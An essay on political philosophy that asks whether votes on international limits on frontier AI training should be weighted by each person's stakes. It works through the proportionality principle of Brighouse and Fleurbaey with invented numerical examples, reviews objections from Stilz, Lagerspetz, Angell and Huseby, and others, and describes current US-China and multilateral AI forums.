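# Weighting votes by stakes in decisions on frontier AI limits

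## What proportional say means and which decisions about frontier AI it would cover

The proportionality principle in democratic theory holds that the more a person stands to gain or lose from a collective decision, the more influence that person should have over it. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed it in 2010 to replace the common view that democracy means equal power for everyone. International limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems, are a hard test for the principle. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these systems, but people everywhere would live with the results and go without any benefits a limit prevented.

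Brighouse and Fleurbaey's cases are towns, nations, firms and families. They did not write about AI, so applying the principle to AI limits extends their argument.

### The principle in a three-person vote

Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the principle in *Democracy and Proportionality*: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They use "power" to mean institutional influence over the outcome, such as a vote, a veto or a right to leave. A person's stake is how much better or worse their interests fare under one option than another. Interests cover how well a life goes overall, not only money. Strong feelings alone do not create a stake, so someone who would be furious about a decision, but whose life would go on exactly as before, has little or no stake in it.

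Suppose three farmers, Ana, Ben and Carla, live along one stream and vote on whether to build a weir. Ana and Ben, upstream, would each gain 2 units on some agreed scale of well-being. Carla, downstream, would lose much of her water and be worse off by 10. If each farmer has one vote, the weir wins 2 to 1. If votes are proportional to stakes, Ana and Ben get 2 each and Carla gets 10, so the weir loses 10 to 4. Carla does not have a veto, though. If she stood to lose only 3, the weir would win 4 to 3.

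The number of votes a person gets depends on the size of their stake, not on whether they stand to gain or lose. If Carla stood to gain 10 and the others to lose 2 each, she would still have ten votes, and would presumably cast them for the weir. This is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey think voting is useful even after someone has estimated the stakes. An outsider can often tell roughly how much a decision matters to a person without knowing which side that person will take. This seems fairly true of AI limits. A worldwide halt to more capable systems would plausibly matter a great deal to people in Nigeria, but whether it would leave them better or worse off is much less obvious.

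A person's stake also depends on which two options are being compared. If the choice were between a high weir and a slightly lower one, and Carla's fields dried out either way, she would have no stake in that vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore want stakes measured separately for each pair of options, and admit that this may be tedious.

### How it differs from more familiar rules

Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat one person, one vote as a special case, right when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption for the citizens of one country in a national election. They add that nobody has ever applied the rule to all of humanity. Most elections give equal votes to a restricted group and none to everyone else, and some votes are unequal even within the group, as when shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own. When Americans elect the government that will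 set American AI policy, a voter in Ohio has a weight of one and a voter in Jakarta has a weight of zero. Equality among Americans does not explain why only Americans get a vote. A rule based on stakes would determine both who votes and how much each vote counts.

The UN General Assembly's rule of one state, one vote is further from proportional say. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so equal votes give each Tuvaluan over 100,000 times the weight of each Indian. Under proportional say, only people have stakes, and a state's share is the sum of its people's stakes. That sum depends on the average stake as well as the population, so a country of 10 million people with an average stake of 6 units (60 million in total) would get more votes than a country of 50 million with an average stake of 1 (50 million in total).

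Proportional say is most closely related to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many scholars trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The principle alone does not specify how much say each person should get. One version gives an equal vote to everyone whose interests are affected beyond some threshold. Another allocates influence in proportion to the effect, which Fung and Gray call the more natural reading, though harder to put into practice. The choice between these versions can decide the outcome. Ana, Ben and Carla are all affected by the weir, so under the threshold version each gets one vote and Carla loses her water. A say could also be something less than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on the people deciding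 to review the effects on others.

Dahl himself worried about where the idea led. He recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much. Fung and Gray reply that implications Dahl found absurd may be advantages when problems cross borders. The friend's suggestion seems worth taking seriously for frontier AI.

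Fung and Gray contrast the all-affected principle with the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who live under an authority's coercive rules. The choice between them matters a lot for AI limits. A treaty that bound only American and Chinese developers would subject few other people to its rules. A Kenyan farmer who faced dangers from the systems the treaty allowed, and could expect little benefit from them, would have a claim under the all-affected principle and probably none under the all-subjected one. The same is true of other risk-only populations, meaning people in any country who bear the dangers of frontier AI with little or no prospect of gain.

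### What follows directly

A person with no stake gets no vote. If a fourth farmer, Dev, draws water from his own spring and neither gains nor loses from the weir, he should stay out of the decision. Anyone with a positive stake should have some power, however small. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this to explain why towns should run their own affairs. In AI policy, the same reasoning would leave Danes to decide how a Danish hospital uses a chatbot, since foreigners have almost no stake in it. But it would give nearly everyone a say in whether anyone trains a system that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, because it is hard to find a person with no stake in that decision.

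Proportional say gives people with equal stakes equal votes. If the only thing at issue in a limit were a small chance of everyone dying, and each life counted the same, every person in the world would get one vote. India and China together would have about 35% of the votes and the United States about 4%. Any case for a different division has to rest on differences in what people stand to gain or lose, such as larger profits for some or larger medical benefits for those who now lack doctors.

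Under proportional say, people get no extra votes for knowledge. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people several votes each, because expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still legitimately gain influence by persuading voters. So frontier states, those whose companies or agencies can build the most capable systems, would get no extra votes for having the best engineers. Their people would get votes in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose.

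Finally, the principle implies that issues with worldwide effects should be decided worldwide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this, writing that the principle "cries out for the establishment of some kind of world government", but they offer no design for one. They also describe the principle as a general guideline, under which it is essential that power rises with stakes but less important that the two are exactly proportional. On that reading, a treaty body with unequal votes would be a step towards the principle, even without a world state.

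Fung and Gray open with a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions gain from the change in climate and others suffer worse storms. Foreign governments have no vote on the project, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Frontier AI also lets a private actor in one jurisdiction create winners and losers everywhere, and governments that feel threatened and have no say might well look for other ways to intervene.

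### The decisions at issue

A frontier AI limit is an international rule that restricts the training, development or spread of the most capable AI systems. These rules come in several kinds, which distribute gains and losses quite differently.

A cap on training limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Such a cap is attractive because very large training runs need many specialized chips, which inspectors could in principle find and monitor. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so systems can become more capable even if the cap stays fixed.

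A ban rules out some kind of development or use altogether. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reviews a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas is skeptical of bans on particular techniques because the same technique can serve harmless and harmful ends. Red lines have done better historically, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. One red line that appears to be gaining support would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Maas prefers rules that target what systems can do. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global governance is the absence of red lines against AI that humans could neither control nor contain.

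Rules on who may build frontier systems keep the technology legal for only some developers. A treaty could set such rules through licenses, and a single government can impose them if it controls something that everyone needs. US export controls on advanced chips already restrict who can get the computing power for frontier training, as Chesterman points out. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and placed controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of some closed models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the chip controls. Foreigners whose prospects depended on these choices had no vote on them.

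States in that position are excluded states, meaning that a limit constrains or affects them but they have no vote in the body that sets it. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.org.cn, expresses their grievance. It compares today's export controls with the start of the nuclear age, when, on its account, dominant powers often used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for restricting access. The commentary is advocacy by an interested party, but its complaint would apply equally to a deal in which Washington and Beijing reserved frontier development for themselves.

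Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle of proportional say to any decision, including those inside private firms, and name the capitalist firm as one of the main places where current practice falls short. Chesterman observes that private firms settle many of the most important questions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Taken strictly, the principle would therefore cover boardroom decisions at AI companies as well as treaty negotiations.

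### Who takes part as of December 2026

Most global rule-making on AI so far is non-binding, according to Chesterman, and no international body has the job of setting limits on frontier training. Such limits might come from the forums below.

After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel between them for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

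The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these steps limits the training of frontier systems. Still, if the two frontier states did agree on a limit, they would probably do it in talks like these, and about four fifths of the world's people would have no formal weight in the decision. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the present, that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI.

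Each of the two countries also has a wider group of partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a pact with countries such as Japan and South Korea to secure the AI supply chain, especially chips. It mainly affects who can get the means to build AI. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The first members also included Russia, Brazil and ten African states, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

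Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November 9 the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The United States is not a member. The ministry describes the organization's focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Membership gives many developing states a seat, but so far the organization works on spreading AI, and its members do not vote on whether anyone may train a more powerful system.

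The UN process includes nearly every state. In 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which set up a series of policy dialogues and an International Scientific Panel on AI. Chesterman reports that the panel met for the first time in July 2026, and that in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The UN was trying to fill a wide gap in participation. It estimated in 2024 that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Despite its broad membership, the UN has little hold over developers. In the compact, governments committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

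## Whether to let say follow stakes: the arguments for and against

Anyone who wants to weight influence over AI limits by stakes has to explain why this is better than giving all states equal influence or giving influence only to the countries that build the systems. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer three arguments for weighting influence by stakes, based on equal respect, autonomy and better outcomes, but they only sketch each one.

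### Three arguments for proportional say

The argument from equal respect starts with the usual defense of one person, one vote, which is that people are moral equals, so institutions should give their interests equal consideration, and everyone should therefore have equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the premise but think the conclusion follows only when everyone has about the same amount at stake. In the vote on the weir, giving everyone an equal vote treats Carla's interests as if they were as small as her neighbors'.

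The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, that a democratic assembly realizes public equality by giving each person an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue against him that with equal votes "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes". They add that people can be respected equally at a high level or a low one. A government that settled every village's affairs by national vote would treat all villagers alike but would not respect any of them very much.

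The second argument concerns autonomy, or control over one's own life. People have more autonomy when they decide the matters that concern only them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to shared decisions, arguing that people with more at stake should have more power. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) rests its whole case for weighted votes on autonomy. Its example has three people, A, B and C, voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who do not. Angell and Huseby assume only that the large stake exceeds the two small ones combined; the table uses stakes of 5 and 1.

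| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (5) | no (1) | no (1) |
| B | no (1) | yes (5) | no (1) |
| C | no (1) | no (1) | yes (5) |
| Equal votes | fails 2 to 1 | fails 2 to 1 | fails 2 to 1 |
| Votes weighted by stake | passes 5 to 2 | passes 5 to 2 | passes 5 to 2 |

With equal votes, each person loses on the proposal they care about most and wins on the two they hardly care about. Each of the three would be 3 units better off if every proposal passed than if every proposal failed. Angell and Huseby concede that most real cases are less tidy, and they claim only that weighting improves people's chances of getting their way on the decisions that affect them most.

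Everyone benefits from weighting in the example because there are three decisions and each person has the largest stake in one of them. A single vote on a training cap could leave some people worse off, with no gains from other decisions to compensate them. Weighting that vote would have to be justified as fair to the people with most at stake in it, not as a bargain that benefits everyone over time.

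Equal votes can sometimes produce the same result as weighted ones. Voters can trade support on issues where they have little at stake for support on issues where they have more, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey count such vote trading among the practices that protect minorities. They also note that a 40% minority with high stakes will win if enough of the other 60% abstain (just over a third of them). The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that including unaffected people does no harm, since they would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that real voters with little at stake often act on prejudice or on mistaken ideas of their interests. Governments with little at stake in an AI limit might also vote with an ally or a donor, so it would be risky to count on them to abstain or vote at random.

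A deeper objection to the autonomy argument is that a tiny share of a huge vote gives nobody control over anything. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, gives the example of dinner with a large group of friends, where you are more autonomous if you order your own meal than if everyone votes on what you will eat. Weighting barely changes this globally, because a person with ten times the average stake would still have about one eight-hundred-millionth of the votes. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, also denies that democracy's value comes from realizing a kind of self-government. The objection seems right about individuals. The people of Nigeria, with about 3% of the world's population, could still affect a close result if they voted together, but this protects their interests more than it makes any one Nigerian self-governing. Equal respect is therefore a better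 basis than autonomy for weighting votes on AI limits.

The third argument is that weighted voting leads to better decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, and everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the larger total benefit wins. The argument depends on estimating the stakes accurately.

### An equal total for everyone

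In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) draw a different conclusion from equality. They hold that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, so they object to dual citizens voting in two countries. As Angell and Huseby describe their proposal, each person would get a fixed amount of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Someone with interests in two places could cast half a vote in each. Goodin and Tanasoca worry that giving people extra votes for extra interests would reward them for owning more.

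Angell and Huseby reply with a story about Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. France is a nuclear power with more influence in the world, so Albert's vote gives him more power than Brita's gives her. Both then fall in love with Australians and acquire the same interest in Australia's border rules. To equalize their total power, Australia would have to give Albert less say than Brita over rules that affect them equally. Angell and Huseby think this treats votes as goods to share out evenly, when the purpose of votes is to let people influence what happens to them. They admit the example is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca do not explain how to measure a state's power.

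Giving everyone the same total number of votes across all public decisions would have some appeal for excluded states. Americans already elect the government with the most influence over frontier AI, so they would get less say than Kenyans in a global body. But the rule would also disadvantage people with many serious problems. Suppose that Erik and Amina each have a stake of 6 in an AI limit. Erik's stakes in all other public decisions add up to 6, while Amina's, which include drought policy, debt relief and malaria control, add up to 18. If both divide their votes in proportion to their stakes, Erik puts half of his on the AI limit and Amina only a quarter of hers. Angell and Huseby see no need to ration votes like this, because giving someone a say in an extra decision takes nothing from people whom that decision does not affect.

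A practical advantage of the proposal is that officials would need much less information about stakes, because people would divide their own votes. Goodin and Tanasoca defend it as an ideal, but it may be more useful as a fallback.

### Rejected suitors and a state's choice to build AI

The best-known objection to giving affected people a vote comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In his example, four men propose to a woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Stilz argues that giving votes in proportion to stakes does not solve the problem. The woman would get the most votes and the suitors fewer, but it is hard to see why they should have any. If her stake were 10, and six relatives and friends with stakes of 2 each all preferred another man, they would even outvote her 12 to 10.

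Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain individual rights as control over matters in which only one person has a stake. That does not cover the marriage case, because the suitors also have a stake. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that the point of giving people a say is to let equals govern their own lives, and a vote that imposed a husband on someone would defeat it. Stilz is unconvinced by attempts to limit the principle to people's interest in governing their own lives, since that surely includes being able to marry the person you love. The objection seems to succeed against the principle in its pure form, so proportional say needs a separate account of personal rights and can apply only to decisions those rights do not cover.

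Stilz then extends the objection from persons to groups. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016 but owed none of them a vote on admissions. The Navajo Nation may choose the language of instruction in its schools without giving a vote to textbook sellers or English teachers. If a people may make such decisions alone, perhaps Americans may decide alone whether to build a more capable AI system.

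The comparison is weaker when a state's actions deprive foreigners of something that is already theirs, such as their lives in an attack that an AI system made possible, because a rejected suitor never had a claim to what he misses out on. Stilz herself holds that self-determination does not entitle a people to do significant harm to others or to threaten their essential rights. So a state that puts foreigners in serious danger by training a system can't appeal to the woman's right to choose her husband. This leaves open how large the danger must be.

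A company that declines to sell its model in Kenya is closer to the woman in the example, at least if Kenyans have no claim of justice to what the model provides. But a treaty that forbids India from training frontier systems is more like married couples banning everyone else from marrying. Indians would have a strong claim to a say in that treaty, because it would restrict what they may do.

Even where outsiders have a claim, Stilz doubts that a vote is the best remedy. In her example, Peruvian factories pollute the air in Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, the Peruvians could vote to keep polluting. An international commission or court might protect the Bolivians better. But this is mainly an objection to equal votes. If each Bolivian would lose 4 units for every 1 that a Peruvian would gain, votes weighted by stake would stop the pollution by 40 million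 to 30 million.

Stilz also worries that voters know little about the lives of distant people and tend to put their compatriots first. Weighting helps somewhat, because people can vote according to their own interests and still reach a fair result. But whoever sets the weights has to understand everyone's interests, and could favor their own compatriots.

### Whether the rich would get more votes

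People with more property often have more to lose, so votes based on stakes might favor the rich. Lagerspetz describes how Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes depending on the tax they paid. Prussia sorted voters into three classes by tax, with equal representation for each class, which let the richest 13 to 20% of men dominate its politics. Defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected large taxpayers more. Lagerspetz calls these systems instruments of class domination, but finds the argument for them consistent. Investors in AI companies could make the same argument today, claiming extra votes on a training cap because it could cost them billions.

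The main reply is that a stake is a matter of well-being, not money. If well-being depends on proportional changes in income, as economists often assume, an investor whose income falls by half loses no more well-being than a farmer whose income falls by half. The farmer may lose more, since he could go hungry. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also allow extra weight for the worse off. Angell and Huseby reject weights based on social justice, but they think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They also point out that large financial interests often face many opposing interests. A small group of poor people who stand to lose land central to their way of life may together outweigh a billionaire with money in the project.

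Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would still get more influence than some poor people, because they have more interests or stronger ones. That seems acceptable if the interests really are stronger. The greater danger is that some stakes are harder to document than others. An AI company can document its expected profits in detail, while a village with no doctor cannot easily document what it would gain from a medical system that doesn't exist yet. A body that accepted only well-documented stakes could unintentionally end up with something like the Prussian system.

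### Whether unequal votes insult equals

Relational egalitarians, who think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, have a different objection. If one person has three votes and another has one, the first has power over shared affairs that the second lacks. On this view, the two are not equals even if the decisions turn out well for both, so larger stakes cannot justify the extra votes. Kolodny and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson both oppose unequal voting weights on roughly these grounds.

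In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff (2019) sympathizes with this approach but finds two ideals in it. One is a society without castes, where nobody ranks above anyone else, and the other is friendship. A friend who insists on choosing where to go on holiday because she is paying or has better taste is not treating the other person as an equal. Viehoff argues that friendship does require equal power, but doubts that its norms apply to large political communities. The ideal of a society without castes does apply to them, but it requires only that any unequal power be justified in a way compatible with people's equal moral worth.

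Stakes seem to provide that kind of justification. Mill's extra votes for the educated ranked people by the quality of their judgment. Carla's ten votes on the weir imply nothing about her judgment or her worth, and she would have none on the use of Dev's spring. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* also defends unequal weights against Anderson and Kolodny, arguing that people can still relate as equals under them and that they are sometimes more just than equal weights. This reply is weaker if the weights never change. A treaty that gave one country's people extra votes on every AI question for fifty years would start to look like a ranking of people.

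Warren finds Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning compelling as a matter of social justice but doubts that any public would accept the result. People regard an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth, and most would see weighted votes as creating different classes of citizen. Warren would keep votes equal and let influence vary in other ways, as it does when parents have more say in schools through parent-teacher associations. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, add that giving some people more votes reduces everyone else's say. Someone with one vote has complete control if nobody else has a vote, but the least say if everyone else has two. So even someone who cares only that everybody has enough of a say has a reason to worry about unequal weights.

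These objections are serious when people already have equal votes. They are much weaker against weighted votes on an AI treaty, because most people now have no vote on the rules at all. Anyone who thinks it insulting to give a Kenyan four fifths of an American's vote should find it more insulting to give the Kenyan none. Lagerspetz holds that a claim to equal power makes sense only within a modern state, and that elsewhere people affected by a decision usually have only a right to be heard. On his view, foreigners could not object to having unequal votes on an AI limit, but they would not be entitled to votes at all.

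### The sovereign equality of states

International law treats states as equals, and the United Nations Charter lists this first among its principles. Equal votes for states protect small countries. Tuvalu has one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, or about 0.5%. If everyone in the world had the same stake, weighting votes by stakes would reduce its share to roughly 0.0001%. Governments of small states could reasonably fear that larger neighbors would decide everything.

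Stilz makes the best moral argument for taking states seriously here. She thinks people are self-determining when they live under institutions whose values and procedures they share, and that a world electorate would often override their self-determination. She imagines that in 1945 the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes. The Americans' majority would not have made the annexation legitimate. Weighted votes might have changed the result, since the Germans had far more at stake, but her objection is that the Americans had no right to vote on it at all.

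This supports a people's right to run its own affairs, which is not the same as a right to an equal share in running everyone's. Tuvaluans can have their own schools whatever Indians do, but they can't have their own level of risk from a worldwide catastrophe. Warren also argues that individuals are the moral units of a democracy, and that states matter because of what they do for individuals. If so, it is hard to justify giving a Tuvaluan far more weight than an Indian in a decision that endangers both equally.

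Sovereignty still limits what a weighted vote may decide. Stilz thinks the only good reason to force a self-governing people to obey global institutions is to secure basic justice for others. On that test, a majority could impose a training cap needed to prevent serious harm abroad, but not one that mainly protected existing AI companies from new competitors, however the votes were weighted.

### Ways of having a say without a vote

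A vote is worth little in a body that can't do what the voter needs. Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, uses this point to argue for many forms of inclusion in many institutions. She notes that companies often consult communities near their operations, but that this commonly produces little more than public relations, because companies aren't set up to serve most of those communities' interests. A community that wants cleaner water may get further by helping to build a regulator, or by working with other groups that can put pressure on the company. Macdonald also counts money, physical security and the freedom to organize as parts of political inclusion, because people need them to influence institutions from outside.

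Her test is useful for AI. A minor role in an agency that could halt a training run might be worth more to a developing state than a full seat in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which cannot halt one.

Macdonald thinks inclusion works best where people share enough interests with the other participants to act together. In decisions about AI, Washington and Beijing could use that condition as an excuse to exclude the states most likely to object. She accepts that her approach gives up some political equality and may leave unjust institutions in place. Lagerspetz's right to be heard has a similar weakness. It can include rights to information, to appeal and to demand reconsideration, but the people in charge can usually listen and then do what they had planned. These rights would be valuable alongside votes and are probably easier to get, but they do not replace votes when a decision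 could kill people.

### Where the case for weighting is strongest

Weighting changes a result only when the people with more at stake are in the minority and the gap in average stakes is larger than the gap in numbers. The Bolivians, at 10 million against 30 million, would need average stakes more than three times those of the Peruvians. Americans and Chinese make up about 21% of the world's people. If they all favored an AI rule that benefited them and endangered everyone else, one equal vote per person worldwide would defeat it. Under proportional say, it would pass only if the average American or Chinese person had nearly four times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere. Most risk-only populations would therefore gain far more from getting an equal vote than from having that vote weighted by stakes.

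Weights matter more for minorities with unusually large stakes. People in a few countries with hardly any doctors might gain much more than average from medical systems that a training cap would delay. If most voters lived in countries with good hospitals, the cap could pass under equal voting even if it did more harm than good.

But voters also have to accept the weights, and Lagerspetz doubts they would. To assign the weights, people must already agree on what the question is, whose interests it affects and how much, and how to balance those interests fairly. He points out that politics is largely a dispute about these things. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say outsiders can judge the size of a stake without knowing its direction. This is true of Carla and her water, but it holds less well for frontier AI, where a government that expects a catastrophe and one that expects cheap medicine will disagree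 about how much everyone has at stake.

The case for unequal weights is therefore strongest for limits that heavily burden an identifiable minority, such as a rule that bars a few named countries from frontier development. It is weaker for a cap meant mainly to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, because people's stakes are nearly equal and one vote per person would already give them say roughly in proportion to those stakes.

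## Defining the decision and what counts as a stake in it

Whether an AI limit burdens some people more than others depends on the alternative to it and on how one measures the burden. A conference that wanted to weight votes by stakes would have to settle both before anyone voted.

### One person, three different stakes

Suppose a conference is choosing among no limit, a cap on training computation and a full halt to the training of more capable systems. Grace lives in a district without a doctor and would gain a lot from medical systems that companies could still build under the cap. Owen owns shares in an AI company. Mei expects no benefit from frontier AI, but attackers could use more capable systems to cut off her city's water and power. The table shows each person's well-being under each option, in invented units.

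| | No limit | Cap | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| Owen | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| Mei | 40 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 190 | 194 | 174 |

A person's stake in each pair of options is the gap between two of these numbers.

| | No limit or cap | Cap or halt | No limit or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Owen | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Mei | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Result | cap wins 15 to 11 | cap wins 21 to 1 | no limit wins 32 to 16 |

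Grace has 4% of the votes if the choice is between no limit and the cap, and 86% if it is between the cap and a halt. Mei has 58% in the first case and 5% in the second.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that giving each person one set of votes for the whole conference, though simpler, misstates what people have at stake in every pair. It can also change the result. If the organizers used the votes in the last column for every pair, the option of no limit would beat the cap 32 to 16, although the cap is better for the three people together.

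With more than two options, the conference could hold a vote on every pair and adopt the option that beats all the others. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) examines this version of the rule. If everyone votes for their own interests, the results can't form a cycle, because each vote picks the option with the higher total. In the example, the cap wins. With one vote each, having no limit would have beaten both alternatives 2 to 1.

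But a third option also gives people a reason to vote tactically. Grace slightly prefers no limit to the cap. If she voted for a halt over the cap, the halt would beat the cap 20 to 2, the cap would still beat no limit, and no limit would still beat the halt. No option would then beat both of the others, and the conference would need a way to break the deadlock. Grace would be taking a big risk, since she could gain 1 unit if no limit won and lose 19 if the halt did.

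### Who chooses the options

Weighted voting can find the best option only "among those which are submitted to the electorate", as Brighouse and Fleurbaey put it. If Owen chaired the conference and offered a choice between no limit and a halt, no limit would win and nobody would get to vote on the cap. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a small, influential group convincing everyone else that a third option isn't feasible, because the group would lose from it. AI companies could do this by insisting that nobody could verify a cap.

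The people who choose the options can also shift the weights without changing the voting rule. Suppose the American and Chinese governments offered two caps, both of which reserved frontier training for licensed companies from their own countries. Brazilians might fare about the same under either, so they would get almost no votes. They would have a large stake in whether to have such licenses at all, but the vote would not include that question.

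Control over which options are voted on can matter more than votes. Marginal Revolution's *The power of the agenda setter* (2023) quotes a paper by S. Nageeb Ali and three colleagues in which a chair proposes changes to an existing policy and voters accept or reject each one. In many settings the chair is "effectively a dictator" because she gets her favorite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though the voters are sophisticated.

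Weighting votes by stakes would restrain the chair somewhat. If the conference measured stakes afresh for each pair of options and people voted in their own interests, every change that passed would raise total well-being. The chair could keep good options off the list, but she couldn't lead the voters step by step to a worse one. In the example, a chair who wanted a halt could not get it, because it loses to both alternatives.

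Voting on the list of options raises the same problem again, since someone has to decide who votes on the list and with what weight. Berndt Rasmussen avoids this by taking the options as given. A conference can't do that, but it could adopt a standing rule for listing options. For example, any group of states with 5% of the world's population could add an option, and "no treaty" would always be on the list.

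### What would happen without a limit

A person's stake in a halt is the difference between their well-being with the halt and without it. Suppose Grace's well-being is 40 now and would stay at 40 under a halt, but would rise to 60 without one. Her stake is 20, even though the halt would leave her no worse off than she is today.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) similarly argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a halt is not a "risk-free baseline", because about 170,000 people die every day and more capable AI might save many of them. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from surgery but is also in danger without it.

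The baseline also has to include rules that governments would impose without a treaty. Suppose the average Indian's well-being would be 70 if anyone could buy advanced chips, 62 under American export controls, and 60 under a treaty that barred India from frontier training. The treaty lowers well-being by 2 units compared with the export controls and by 10 compared with free sale. A frontier state could therefore cut Indians' stakes in the treaty from 10 units to 2 by tightening its controls just before the talks. The conference could prevent this by fixing the baseline at an earlier date or by making the export controls one of the options.

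Finally, each option needs a duration. A five-year halt and a permanent one involve different stakes, especially for people who don't expect to live another ten years. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, so someone voting on a five-year halt has reason to ask whether it would be extended.

### Feelings, money and years of healthy life

Once the options are clear, the conference still needs a measure of how much each person would gain or lose. Suppose a cap would delay both profits and new medical systems. Paul is a 70-year-old investor in California with excellent doctors. Halima is 20, lives in rural Chad and has barely heard of AI. The cap would leave both worse off than no limit would, but their shares of the votes would depend almost entirely on the measure. The figures are again invented.

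| Measure | Paul | Halima | Paul's share of their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of feeling, from 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Money lost | $5,000,000 | $400 | 99.99% |
| Years of healthy life lost | 0.1 | 3 | 3% |

Strength of feeling is easy to ask about but is a poor guide to a person's stake. A conference that used it would reward people for exaggerating and give almost no weight to those who know little about frontier AI, however much it might harm them. People can also get used to bad treatment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention the difficult case of women who support decisions that confirm their own subordination. Feelings do matter when they make a life go better or worse, as years of dread about AI would, but that harm is usually small compared with losing one's life or livelihood.

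Measuring stakes in money would capture company profits, chip sales and wages lost to automation, but it would miss most of what makes AI frightening or promising unless someone put a price on lives. What people can pay to avoid a loss also depends on what they own. Halima might be able to offer only a few hundred dollars to save her life, while Paul might spend that much to avoid a long wait at an airport. Berndt Rasmussen considers letting people buy votes, so that those with more at stake would buy more, but notes that this assumes everyone values money equally.

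Measuring stakes in years of healthy life would capture deaths in an attack, illnesses that AI might cure and deaths that a halt might fail to prevent. A year of a poor person's life would count as much as a year of a rich person's. Researchers often adjust the count for quality, so that a year in severe pain counts for less than a year in good health.

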